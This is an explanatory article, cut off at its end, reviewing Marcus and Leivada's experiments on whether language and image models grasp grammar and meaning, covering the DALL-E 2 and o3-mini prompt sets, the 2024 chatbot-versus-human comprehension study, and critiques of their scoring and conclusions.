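# Gary Marcus's experiments with Evelina Leivada on whether AI models understand language

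## The question, the authors and the ways to test a model

Between 2022 and 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the linguist Evelina Leivada and several colleagues ran a series of tests to find out whether AI models understand language. Most of the models were large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. One item from the largest test consists of the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and the question "In this context, did Mary deceive Lucy?" The answer is yes. A reader has to notice that the second half of the sentence is in the passive, so Mary did the deceiving even though her name comes last. The verb is common, and answering requires no knowledge of the world.

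For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 deliberately easy questions of this kind. They reasoned that a system which works out the meaning of sentences as people do would answer correctly and give the same answer each time, while one that relies on patterns in its training text might sound fluent and still get answers wrong. From the wrong answers, they concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language, perhaps because they have no "compositional operator", a component that would build the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar. Leivada went further in a summary for ICREA, the Catalan research institution where she holds a post, writing that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference".

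A wrong answer does not establish that much by itself. People also make mistakes on such questions, which Dentella and colleagues attribute to limited memory, distraction or a different reading of a verb. They see no comparable explanation for the models' errors, so they treat them as gaps in what the models know. Much of the later criticism was about whether it is fair to treat the two differently.

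### The authors and their papers

Marcus is in the psychology department at New York University and is a prominent critic of AI companies' claims about their systems. Leivada worked at Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona when the series began and later moved to the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Vittoria Dentella, also a linguist at Rovira i Virgili, is first author on the chatbot study. Elliot Murphy studies language in the neurosurgery department of the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, and Fritz Günther is a psychologist at Humboldt University in Berlin.

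The joint papers, in the order in which they first appeared:

- October 2022: Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) gave DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for turning a written prompt into a picture, prompts that covered eight grammatical phenomena.
- February 2023: Dentella and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint, which grew into the comparison of seven chatbots with 400 people that *Scientific Reports* published in 2024.
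- July 2023: Marcus, Leivada and Murphy (2023), in *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, set out the theoretical position behind the tests.
- February 2025: Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The journal *Biolinguistics* published the study that December, with Raquel Montero as a sixth author and "ChatGPT" in the title in place of "o3".

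Marcus is not the first author of any of the three experiments on this list, and he is fourth of five authors on the chatbot study. The Autonomous University of Barcelona's *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025), a summary for general readers, names Leivada as that study's senior author. It also cites Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* for the related point that AI systems are indifferent to the truth behind their words. Marcus had also taken part in an earlier, smaller trial of DALL-E 2, which Marcus (2022) reported after fourteen prompts in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*.

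### What the authors say models lack

The experiments all concern compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning comes from the meanings of its words and the way they are combined. Leivada and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the dog is chasing the man" and "the man is chasing the dog". The words are the same, but the events differ because in English the chaser comes before the verb and the target comes after it. Somebody who knew the words but not the grammar could tell that a dog, a man and a chase were involved, but would have to guess who was chasing whom. DALL-E 2's pictures looked rather like guesses of this kind. Every picture showed a man and a dog, but often it did not show who was chasing whom. English-speaking children use word order to work this out by the age of three.

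The item about John, Mary and Lucy tests the same principle with an added difficulty. "Lucy was deceived by Mary" reverses the usual order, and only the words "was" and "by" signal this. A reader who always assumes the first person named is the doer will get the item wrong.

Leivada and colleagues say that a system needs more than linguistic input to do this reliably. It must also map sentences onto a separate store of concepts, with its own rules for combining them and drawing inferences, and with some notion of true and false, fact and fiction. Their example is the word "newspaper", which can mean a physical object or an institution. In their view, statistics about which words occur together do not supply the concepts that such a word connects.

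*A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* treats this as a question about science, asking whether a language model is an informative representation of the human capacity for language or a powerful tool with no theory in it. Its authors lean to the second view, and Dentella and colleagues argue for it explicitly. Neural networks of this type are universal function approximators, which means that a large enough one can come close to any mathematical function. A theory of human language should explain why languages have the properties they have and not others, but a device that could have fitted almost anything explains little by fitting English. Dentella and colleagues compare the model to a painter who reproduces a face from photographs, which does not mean that the painter knows the person.

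I think a defender would answer at this point that the argument concerns the wrong object.

Showing that a network could in principle learn something is little evidence that a particular trained model has learned it, and some researchers put forward the trained model itself as a theory.

The journal version, *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Leivada, Marcus and colleagues, 2025), adds a claim about grounding, the connection between words and experience of the world. When people read, their expectations about a sentence's likely meaning affect how they recognise its words. The authors hypothesise that models cannot do this because they have no experience to draw on and rely on fixed associations between words and the lists of numbers that represent them. To test this, they used "leet", in which digits replace letters, as in "l33t t4sk" for "leet task". People decoded such sentences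 very well, but the models struggled. The authors conclude that making models larger will not be enough to give them the missing abilities.

Failing at leet is weak evidence that a model lacks grounding, though. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and a digit in the middle of a word splits it into unfamiliar tokens. A model could fail at leet for that reason and still handle the same sentence in normal spelling.

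### The case that models have learned grammar

Other researchers consider the same kind of system a striking success. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as which strings are possible words and how words combine into valid sentences. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judge that models are near human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence.

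Mahowald and colleagues draw the line there because of evidence from the brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. If language and thought are separable in people, then a model that reasons badly may still be a good model of language, and they call it a fallacy to infer that it must be a bad one.

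It isn't clear which side of this line the item about Mary and Lucy falls on. Interpreting a passive sentence is a matter of grammar, but some of the 40 questions involve five people and four events, and remembering who did what to whom looks more like keeping track of a situation. A wrong answer could therefore come from a failure at either task, and the yes or no alone isn't enough to determine which.

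The psychologist Steven Piantadosi goes further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argues that the success of the models undermines nearly every strong version of the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with much of the machinery of grammar. He also says the models "implement genuine theories of language", with representations of both syntax and meaning, which directly contradicts Marcus and Leivada. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) take a position in between in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They argue that models can help answer basic questions about language but do not make linguistic theory unnecessary.

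On grounding, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) answer in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that language already contains much information about the world. Generations of speakers have put useful distinctions into their words, so a strong enough learner can recover many of the underlying concepts and causal relations from language alone. There is also newer evidence on grammar. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, drew two correct syntactic trees (diagrams of how words group into phrases) for an ambiguous sentence, one for each meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models handle only strings of words, though drawing a tree is a different task from understanding a sentence while reading it.

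### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The two camps also tend to test models differently. The answer to a comprehension question, like the one about Mary and Lucy, can be worked out from a short text. These questions need no technical vocabulary, and ordinary people can take the same test. But a guesser has an even chance of getting a yes/no question right, so it takes many questions to show anything.

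A grammaticality judgment is a judgment about whether a sentence is well formed. "The key to the drawers are on the table" is not, because "key" is singular. In harder cases, ordinary speakers' judgments can differ from the idealised judgment, which is the one that follows from a formal theory of grammar. Many people at first accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", although it makes no coherent comparison. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" sounds wrong but is grammatical. It means that the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack.

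In an earlier study without Marcus, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked models for such judgments and found them often wrong and biased towards "yes". Some researchers objected that a model might use grammar correctly but lack the skill of talking about language, which judging a sentence requires. Dentella and colleagues cite this objection as their reason for moving to comprehension questions.

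Both methods are forms of prompting: the tester puts a question in words and scores the written reply. The alternative is to skip the reply and read the model's probabilities. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the token that comes next in a text. At every point such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these, and because the product quickly becomes tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

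log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

To test agreement, a researcher compares this sum for "The key to the drawers is on the table" and for the same sentence with "are". The model passes if the correct sentence scores higher, so nobody has to ask it what "grammatical" means. Dentella, Günther and Leivada object to equating probability with grammaticality. Following Chomsky, they argue that whether a sentence is grammatical cannot depend on how probable it is, since a grammatical sentence may be one that nobody would ever say. This objection is weaker when the two sentences differ in a single word, because the rarity of the other words affects both scores.

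The two methods can give different results for the same item. In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked whether Mary deceived Lucy, and it gives a probability of 0.50 to starting its reply with "In", 0.12 to "Yes" and 0.08 to "No". A comparison of log probabilities counts the item as correct, because the natural logarithm for "Yes", the correct answer, is higher than the one for "No" (about −2.12 against −2.53). But the most likely written reply begins with "In", and it may continue "In this context, it is impossible to say", which a scorer will mark as wrong. Google's Gemini gave a reply like this to another of the 40 questions, whose correct answer was also yes.

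Both scores are imperfect. The log probabilities show a preference that a chatbot user would never see, and the written reply mixes that preference with the model's habits of hedging and explaining. Log probabilities can also overstate how much a model understands. A model that prefers "Yes" after almost any question will pass the items whose answer is yes without understanding them. To guard against this, 20 of the 40 questions have the answer yes and 20 have the answer no.

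Chance also affects a chatbot's answers. It usually draws each token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often, rather than always picking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model in the example can now answer only "Yes" or "No", which makes their probabilities 60% and 40%. It then says "Yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 69% at 0.5, and practically always at 0.

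This matters for any test that repeats its questions, as the chatbot study did by asking each one three times. At a temperature of 1, this model would give the same answer all three times in only 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³). At a temperature of 0, it would almost always give the same answer, although its underlying preference would be no stronger.

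## Small prompt sets scored by the authors: DALL-E 2 and o3-mini

Two of the three experiments had no human participants. The authors wrote the prompts for DALL-E 2 and o3-mini themselves and decided which outputs were correct. This method is a quick way to look for weaknesses in a new system, and linguists have long relied on their own judgments of example sentences. But the scores depend on decisions that nobody outside the team checked.

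### Forty sets of prompts for DALL-E 2

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) wrote five sets of prompts for each of their eight grammatical phenomena. Each set was either one prompt or a pair to compare, and DALL-E 2 usually returned four pictures per prompt. The authors used the first batch without selecting the better pictures. They published every picture in an appendix, with a score for each set and a short reason, so readers can check the scoring. The averages below come from those scores.

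| Phenomenon | One of the five sets, with its score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Passives | "The glass was broken by the man" (25%) | 5% |
| Coordination | "The man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice" (0%) | 20% |
| Negation | "A tall woman without a handbag" (0%) | 25% |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | "The man is eating a sandwich and the woman an apple" (50%) | 25% |
| Word order | "The dog is chasing the man" / "The man is chasing the dog" (12.5%) | 33.5% |
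| Pronouns and reflexives | "The man paints a picture of him/himself" (0%) | 40% |
| Comparatives | "The bowl has more cucumbers than strawberries" (0%) | 45% |
| Structural ambiguity | "The man saw the lion with the binoculars" (25%) | 50% |

The average over all 40 sets is about 30%. The appendix gives one wrong score, 67.5% for pictures of a man giving a woman a letter. The note beside it lists five correct pictures out of eight, which is 62.5%. Correcting the score lowers the word-order average to 32.5% and barely changes the overall average.

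The most informative prompt sets reverse who does what. DALL-E 2 correctly drew a man watering a plant in all four pictures, but a plant watering a man in none. It drew a mother combing a boy's hair in three of four pictures, but a boy combing his mother's hair in none. Unlike a plant watering a man, a boy combing his mother's hair isn't a strange thing to ask for. DALL-E 2 seems to have drawn the more usual event regardless of word order.

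The results for comparatives were similar. Every picture for "more cucumbers than strawberries" had more strawberries, and so did every picture for the equivalent "fewer strawberries than cucumbers". With peas and carrots, both wordings scored 75%. A system that ignored the comparison and drew its usual mix of each pair of foods would produce these results, so the 45% average probably depends heavily on which foods were chosen.

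The 5% for passives is harder to interpret. Four of the five sets had no active version to compare with, and the fifth, about a woman breaking a vase, scored 0% for the active and the passive together, though the main text calls the pictures for the active sentence "somewhat accurate". Most of the passive pictures lost marks because they showed no people. These prompts can't show whether DALL-E 2 has trouble with the passive or just tends to draw broken crockery without the person who broke it.

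Some of the scoring was also strict. The prompts about a man giving a woman a comb scored 0% because the comb was in the man's hands in all the pictures. But a still picture shows only one moment, and a person handing something over is often still holding it. The scoring was more lenient for ambiguous prompts, where a picture could pass by showing either meaning. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much agreement among viewers should count as a success, and suggest that future studies ask people to describe the pictures or choose between descriptions.

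### What chance means for a picture

The paper concludes that DALL-E 2 generally performs "at or near chance", but a request for a picture has no fixed chance level, as a yes/no question does. A picture chosen at random would almost never show a man giving a woman a letter, so 30% is very good by that standard. If a picture contains a man, a dog and a chase, assigning the roles at random would be right half the time. DALL-E 2 got one picture in eight right on that set, partly because some of the pictures showed no chase.

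The chance level for negation varies by prompt. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out that a generator can satisfy "a cup that is not flying" while ignoring the word "not", because cups rarely fly. In the DALL-E 2 study, the negation set with the highest score, 75%, described a boy in a green T-shirt "without red buttons", and T-shirts rarely have buttons.

A matching task supports the diagnosis of a problem with word order more directly than the scores for DALL-E 2's own pictures do. The Winoground test asks models to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, so guessing has a known success rate. DALL-E 2 was built partly on CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures. Marcus noted in the report of the earlier trial, written with the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson, that neither CLIP nor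 any other model tested on Winoground did significantly better than chance.

The prompts in that trial were deliberately harder than the ones people were showing off at the time, and DALL-E 2 drew ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully correct for five of the fourteen prompts, but all ten were correct for none of them. The researchers noted that the first figure matters to an artist who will choose the best picture, and the second to anyone who needs a reliable system.

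It also shows how much results vary between batches. A prompt about a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas" gave six correct pictures out of ten. When the authors asked for an oil painting of the same scene, they got five, and a second attempt with similar wording gave two. The two painting batches together had a success rate of 35%. At that rate, a batch of four would contain no correct picture about 18% of the time (0.65⁴), so a 0% in the later study's appendix doesn't mean that DALL-E 2 could never draw the scene.

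The 2022 study compared DALL-E 2 with children by citing the ages at which children master each construction, which other researchers had established using different sentences. Murphy, de Villiers and Morales (2025) made a closer comparison in *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E*. They tested DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on sentences from comprehension tests that several hundred children aged two to seven had taken. The tasks still differ, since a child can pass a comprehension test without drawing anything.

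### Later image generators

Other researchers have since used larger samples and independent judges. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on relations between objects and people, and *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) repeated the test with DALL-E 3. In the later study, 178 people viewed grids of 18 pictures and clicked on those that matched a sentence such as "a potato under a spoon". On average, 45% of participants reported a match, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts.

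Their results are also relevant to the plants and combs. Prompts made of more common phrases tended to get better pictures (a correlation of 0.43), as one would expect if the generator falls back on familiar arrangements. With only 35 prompts, this is suggestive at most.

DALL-E 3 was also tested on negation, with prompts for "something that is not a" potato, sheep and so on. When it received these prompts unchanged, participants judged that the image matched the prompt only 12.3% of the time. Normally a language model rewrites the prompt first, and this raised the figure to 40.7%. Some rewrites replaced the unwanted object with another, such as a potato with an apple, so the image generator never received the word "not". Tests of a whole product can therefore measure the language model as much as the image generator. Marcus wrote in a later newsletter that one can easily get better results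 from such tools, but that their first answers often still show a lack of full comprehension.

By 2026, image generators had become much better at simple spatial relations. GenEval, an automatic test, checks whether objects appear in the right number, colour and position. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), the report on a new generator, gives GenEval position scores of 0.85 for that model and 0.76 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image, against 0.34 and 0.22 for the older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev. Scores are lower on harder spatial questions. In *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a test of 23 models, Qwen-Image got 60.6% overall, and its scores on the ten types of question ranged from 28.6% to 80.2%. *SANEval* (2026) also found that models still have trouble with prompts that combine several objects, attributes, counts or positions.

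Image models can produce the requested number of objects when it is small, but fail when it is large. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested five open models by changing only the number in the prompt and keeping the same random starting noise. For requests of two to eight objects, when the images contained different numbers of objects, the larger request produced more 80–99% of the time. Above ten, models rarely produce the exact number. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in five commercial systems, and every method they tried was weak above 50 objects.

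Models have improved least at handling negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven model configurations on matched prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear both times. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt was negative, but it hardly changed between "near" (45.8%) and "far from" (43.2%).

Commercial systems also mishandle negation. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used software to rate how strongly an object appears when the prompt asks for it and when the prompt excludes it, then subtracted the second rating from the first. A perfect score would be 1. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, and three open models scored below 0.04. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the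 software gave even requested objects an average rating of only about 0.64. Still, the models often ignored the negation and drew the excluded object, though they almost never reversed it by drawing an object only when told to leave it out. Ignoring negation fits the impression of Leivada and colleagues that DALL-E 2 picked out some of the words but missed the grammar connecting them.

None of these benchmarks reuses the original 40 prompts, so they can't show how a current generator would score on those prompts. The 2022 study found a weakness that has lasted, at least on negation. Its broader suggestion that the failures reflect a qualitative difference from human language processing is harder to reconcile with the rapid gains on position.

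### Twenty-six prompts for o3-mini

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, used the same approach on a reasoning model, but with sentences that linguists construct to test a theory instead of everyday ones. They gave o3-mini-high 26 prompts in the chat interface, then ran each prompt three more times through OpenAI's API. The results were very similar across runs, but repeating a prompt doesn't show how the model would do on other sentences of the same kind, and they tested several constructions with only one or two sentences.

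The model handled the first seven prompts well. One asked whether "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical. It is, if "dog" can also be a verb meaning to follow someone persistently:

Dogs [dogs dog] dog dogs.

The words in brackets are a relative clause with "that" left out, as in "people [I know]". The first word is the subject, the fourth is the main verb and the last is the object. So the sentence means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs.

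This type of example is well known, and the answer might have been in a model's training text. The authors therefore invented a word, "glart", which could be a noun for a kind of creature or a verb meaning to please, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The first five words have the same structure as the dog sentence. The sixth is a noun with no role in the sentence. It could begin another relative clause, but that clause would need a verb, as in "glarts [glarts glart]". The model answered that the sentence was grammatical. It gave the same answer after the authors added two more nouns, and drew a tree that contained more copies of the verb than the sentence did.

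It made a similar mistake with "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Here there are three subjects and only two verbs:

The doctor [the nurse [the hospital had hired] ___ ] met John.

In the test sentence, the hospital had hired the nurse and the doctor met John, but there is no verb for what the nurse did to the doctor. The model accepted the sentence, and when the authors asked for a syntax tree, it added a second "met" to fill the gap.

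The third type is the "Escher sentence", named after the artist who drew impossible staircases. "More women have finished university than men have" compares two numbers. The test item "More women have finished university than he has" begins the same way, but "he" is a single person, so there is no second number to compare. The model commented only on the structure of such sentences and called them acceptable. Ordinary readers often overlook this problem too, as they do the missing verb.

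### Judging sentences and breaking rules

In a longer test, the model had to judge whether 16 sentences were grammatical. It rejected all 11 that the authors considered ungrammatical, such as "Mike tries will win", but also rejected three of the five they considered grammatical. Because it rejected 14 of the 16 sentences, some of its success on the ungrammatical ones may come from a general tendency to reject.

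The answer key is also open to dispute. One of the three sentences the model was marked wrong for rejecting was "John likes Mary's picture of himself". The 2022 DALL-E 2 paper states that a word like "himself" must refer to someone mentioned within its own domain. On the usual textbook definition, the domain here is "Mary's picture of himself", because that phrase has its own subject, Mary, so John is outside it. The model rejected the sentence because John was "too far removed", which is more or less the textbook answer. Some linguists make an exception for phrases about pictures, so the authors can defend their key, but the sentence is a poor test of a model. Another of the three, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", is acceptable only if Saul is something that can be won, such as a pet or a robot. Rejecting the third, about people who "expected that pictures of each other would be in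 the room", is a more convincing error.

A second test asked the model to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability. It recognised the clearly bad ones and most of the good ones, but placed only one of the ten partly acceptable sentences in the right class. The authors counted two more as correct because the model called them unacceptable for sensible reasons. They took the ratings from the linguistics literature and did not ask people to sort the same list. Their examples of sentences the model should have found odd include "The salmon was fast and delicious", which many readers might accept as a mild joke.

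The model also had difficulty producing bad grammar on purpose. Asked for a complex ungrammatical sentence, it wrote something surreal but well formed. The authors observe that a person could just recite a list of random words. The model's next attempt was "Who did who see?", which the authors count as a normal question. Many syntacticians would call it ungrammatical because the object's question word has moved past the subject's, as in "What did who buy?"

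Six prompts asked for violations of this kind. The authors judged that the model produced an ungrammatical sentence for three of them, each time after they had corrected it. Four of the six also required an error in one sentence caused by the syntax of another, and the model never produced one. This is a difficult task, and failing it is weak evidence about ordinary comprehension.

Murphy and colleagues call the work preliminary and the samples small and unsystematic, and they acknowledge that they have no human scores to support claims about human-level performance. They also say that some of the bad trees could result from trouble with the drawing tool. Yet they write in the abstract that deep learning has hit a wall in compositionality that "cannot readily be surmounted" just by adding computing power. A test of one model can't establish this, because finding out what more computing power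 does requires comparing models that use different amounts of it. The model they tested, o3-mini, was also the small version of o3. Murphy and colleagues quote OpenAI presenting it as an advance in what "small models" can achieve, but elsewhere call it the company's most advanced model.

### A contrary result from o1

In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023, revised 2025) judged o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, much more favourably. They wrote 120 new items, 30 for each of four tasks, so that a model was unlikely to have seen the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the replies, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

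One task used ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". Eliza may want a plaster cast removed, or she may want a woman expelled. Each model had to say whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a syntax tree for each meaning. Every sentence was ambiguous, so a model could get the first part right by always saying yes. The trees are better evidence, and o1 drew them correctly for 63% of the sentences, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 got 33% or less. On sentences with phrases nested inside phrases of the same type, o1 scored 87% and the others about 36%. On sentences with moved words, such as the "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?", o1 scored 93% and the others 27% or less.

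The fourth task tested sound patterns in invented languages. The model had to work out from 40 made-up words which sounds changed and where. It correctly identified where the sounds changed in 19 of 30 languages (63%), while the other models scored below 14%. Memorization can't explain much of this result, because the languages did not exist before the study.

Beguš and colleagues also tested the type of nested sentence that o3-mini had failed on. They gave o1 "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" and asked it to add another layer of nesting. It produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This is almost unreadable, but it is grammatical because each of the four subjects has its own verb: Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, the prose expressed the worldview,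 and the worldview was unprecedented.

Murphy and colleagues cite this claim and say that their own results, including those on nested sentences, give a more pessimistic picture. But the two studies used different methods as well as different models. Beguš and colleagues had independent markers and many more items per construction, and they mostly asked for analyses of well-formed sentences. Murphy and colleagues tested whether o3-mini would notice that something was wrong. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second if it tends to repair what it reads, and the extra "met" and copies of "glart" look like repairs. Neither study gave one model both the complete and the incomplete version of the same nested sentence, which would have tested this directly.

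## The 2024 comparison of seven chatbots with 400 people

Unlike the DALL-E 2 and o3-mini tests, the chatbot study had human participants. Dentella and colleagues put 40 comprehension questions to seven models between December 2023 and February 2024. They put the same questions to 400 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The project began with a February 2023 preprint that tested only GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and had no human participants. The authors chose seven kinds of rare or awkward sentence because the model's training text would have contained few of them. By their count, GPT-3 failed on six of the seven kinds, and only 4 of its 19 replies were correct (21%). Some of this scoring was harsh. GPT-3 rightly rejected "The key to the drawers are on the table" and corrected it, but the authors marked the reply wrong because the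 model had also written "How would you correct it?", as if it were writing both sides of the conversation.

By 2024 they had moved the rare sentences to the introduction and built the experiment on common verbs and constructions. This made failures more informative, because a model that fails on a rare construction may simply have seen too few examples of it, but that is a weak explanation for failing on a common verb like "hugged". They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find effortless are often the hardest to engineer. A model might do well on specialised legal or medical questions and still misread a simple sentence.

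### The questions and the scoring

The questions vary in how many people and events the reader has to follow. Four examples:

| Text | Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" | Was Molly kissed? | No | Molly did the kissing |
| "Molly saw Mary hugging John and Molly was hugged by Mary" | Did Molly hug John? | No | Mary did all the hugging |
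| "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" | Was Franck read to? | Yes | John read to him |
| "Flavia and Jack avoided Mary and Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia" | Did Franck avoid anyone? | No | Others avoided Franck |

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral AI. Each model answered every question three times with no length restriction (the open-length setting) and three times with instructions to use a single word (the one-word setting). This produced 240 replies per model and 1,680 in all.

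The people gave 24,000 replies, or 60 each, which is enough for 20 questions asked three times. The total should therefore be 25,680, but Dentella and colleagues give 26,680 in both the July 2024 preprint and the published abstract. This looks like a one-digit error, and it does not affect the results.

The researchers measured accuracy by marking each reply right or wrong against the target answer. In the one-word setting, they scored leniently and ignored any inconsistencies in what a model wrote. They gave each question a stability score of 1 if all three replies agreed and 0 if one differed from the other two.

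The authors also analyse the human replies in both settings. But according to *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the people gave only one-word answers. If so, the open-length setting was a different task for the two groups, because only the models had to produce an explanation that could go wrong.

### How accurate and how stable the replies were

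ChatGPT-4 answered correctly 83% of the time, significantly more often than any other model. Falcon and Llama 2 each got 66%. Only these three beat chance. Bard was significantly below chance, with a coefficient in the statistical analysis that corresponds to about 33% accuracy on a typical question.

The authors pooled all seven models and found no significant difference from chance (p = .087). The abstract's statement that language models "perform at chance accuracy" is based on this result, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the true figure is 50%. The pooled estimate corresponds to about 56% on a typical question, with a margin of error from roughly 49% to 62%, so the models as a group could well have been somewhat better than chance.

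Reported stability ranges from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon, with Gemini at 80%. The coefficients in the July 2024 preprint don't quite fit this ranking, since Mixtral's implies a stability of about 54%, lower than Bard's. The researchers tested whether a model's three replies matched more than half the time. This is a demanding standard, because someone answering yes or no by tossing a coin would give three matching replies only 25% of the time, so even 54% is far from random.

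Gemini's answers had high stability but low accuracy, which means it often repeated the same wrong answer. A fixed misreading or a tendency to hedge on certain questions could explain this pattern, but guessing could not.

Rakshit and colleagues reject the comparison of stability between people and models. They infer from the models' replies that the experimenters did not start a new conversation for each question, so a model may have treated a repeated question as a sign that its last answer was wrong. People could have assumed the same, but they could also see that every question was being repeated automatically. I therefore put more weight on the accuracy results.

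### What the coefficients mean

To compare people with models, the authors used a mixed-effects logistic regression. This method estimates how the chance of a correct reply depends on who is answering and in which setting, while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder and some respondents better than others. The coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a correct reply divided by the probability of a wrong one. Written out, the result is:

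log-odds = 3.270 − 3.508 × M − 0.228 × W + 1.276 × M × W

M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, and W is 1 in the one-word setting and 0 in the open-length setting. For a model answering in one word, the sum is 3.270 − 3.508 − 0.228 + 1.276 = 0.810. The formula 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a log-odds value x back into a probability, which here is 69%. The same calculation gives the other three figures:

| Respondent | Open-length | One-word |
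|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 96% | 95% |
| Typical model | 44% | 69% |

These figures describe a typical respondent on a typical question, so they differ from plain averages. Hard questions and struggling participants pulled the people's plain average down to about 90%.

The same conversion for stability gives 91% for people and 71% for models when answers can be longer, and 90% and 80% in the one-word setting. On both measures, the gap is large in either setting but much smaller when the models answer in one word.

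### Why one word made such a difference

The instruction to use one word raised a typical model's accuracy by 25 points, even though it adds no information about who hugged whom. At least two explanations for this have little to do with understanding.

One possible explanation for the gain is that a model can't hedge when it has to answer with a single word, yes or no. A model that knows the answer to 44% of the questions would score 44% if it could reply freely and admitted that it couldn't tell on the rest. If it had to say yes or no, it would guess on the rest, get half of them right and score 72%, close to the actual figure of 69%. The models may not have behaved this neatly, but luck alone could account for a gain of this size.

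In the open-length setting, a model can reply "yes", "no" or refuse to decide, and a refusal always counts as wrong. This makes 50% the wrong benchmark, so a score of 44% doesn't mean that the models did worse than guessing. Refusals may also partly explain Bard's low overall score.

The other explanation is that a scorer can find more to object to in a long reply. In the preprint of the same retest, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) found open-length replies that the original authors had marked wrong even though the answer was right.

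The effect of reply length also varied by model. Goldberg and colleagues give one-word scores of 76% for Falcon and 81% for ChatGPT-4. Since half of each model's replies came from each setting, the open-length scores must have been about 56% and 85%. Falcon thus scored about 20 points lower with open-length replies. ChatGPT-4, the best model in the study, scored slightly higher, contrary to one of the study's main findings, though a difference of about five replies in 120 could be chance.

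Gemini's answer to the question about Franck illustrates the hedging. The text states that John read to Franck, so Franck was read to, but Gemini replied that it was impossible to say. A person might find the sentence clumsy but would be unlikely to call the question unanswerable.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models made more errors than people did, and that these errors were "distinctly non-human" in kind. Gemini's reply does look strange, but if the people gave only one-word answers, the study has no human explanations to compare it with. Some people also got the questions wrong, and we don't know how they would have explained their answers.

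### From wrong answers to a missing operator

The models got some questions right, missed others that were no harder, and changed their answers when questions were repeated. The researchers think this inconsistency shows that the models exploit accidental regularities in their training data, and they suggest that the lack of a compositional operator may be the reason.

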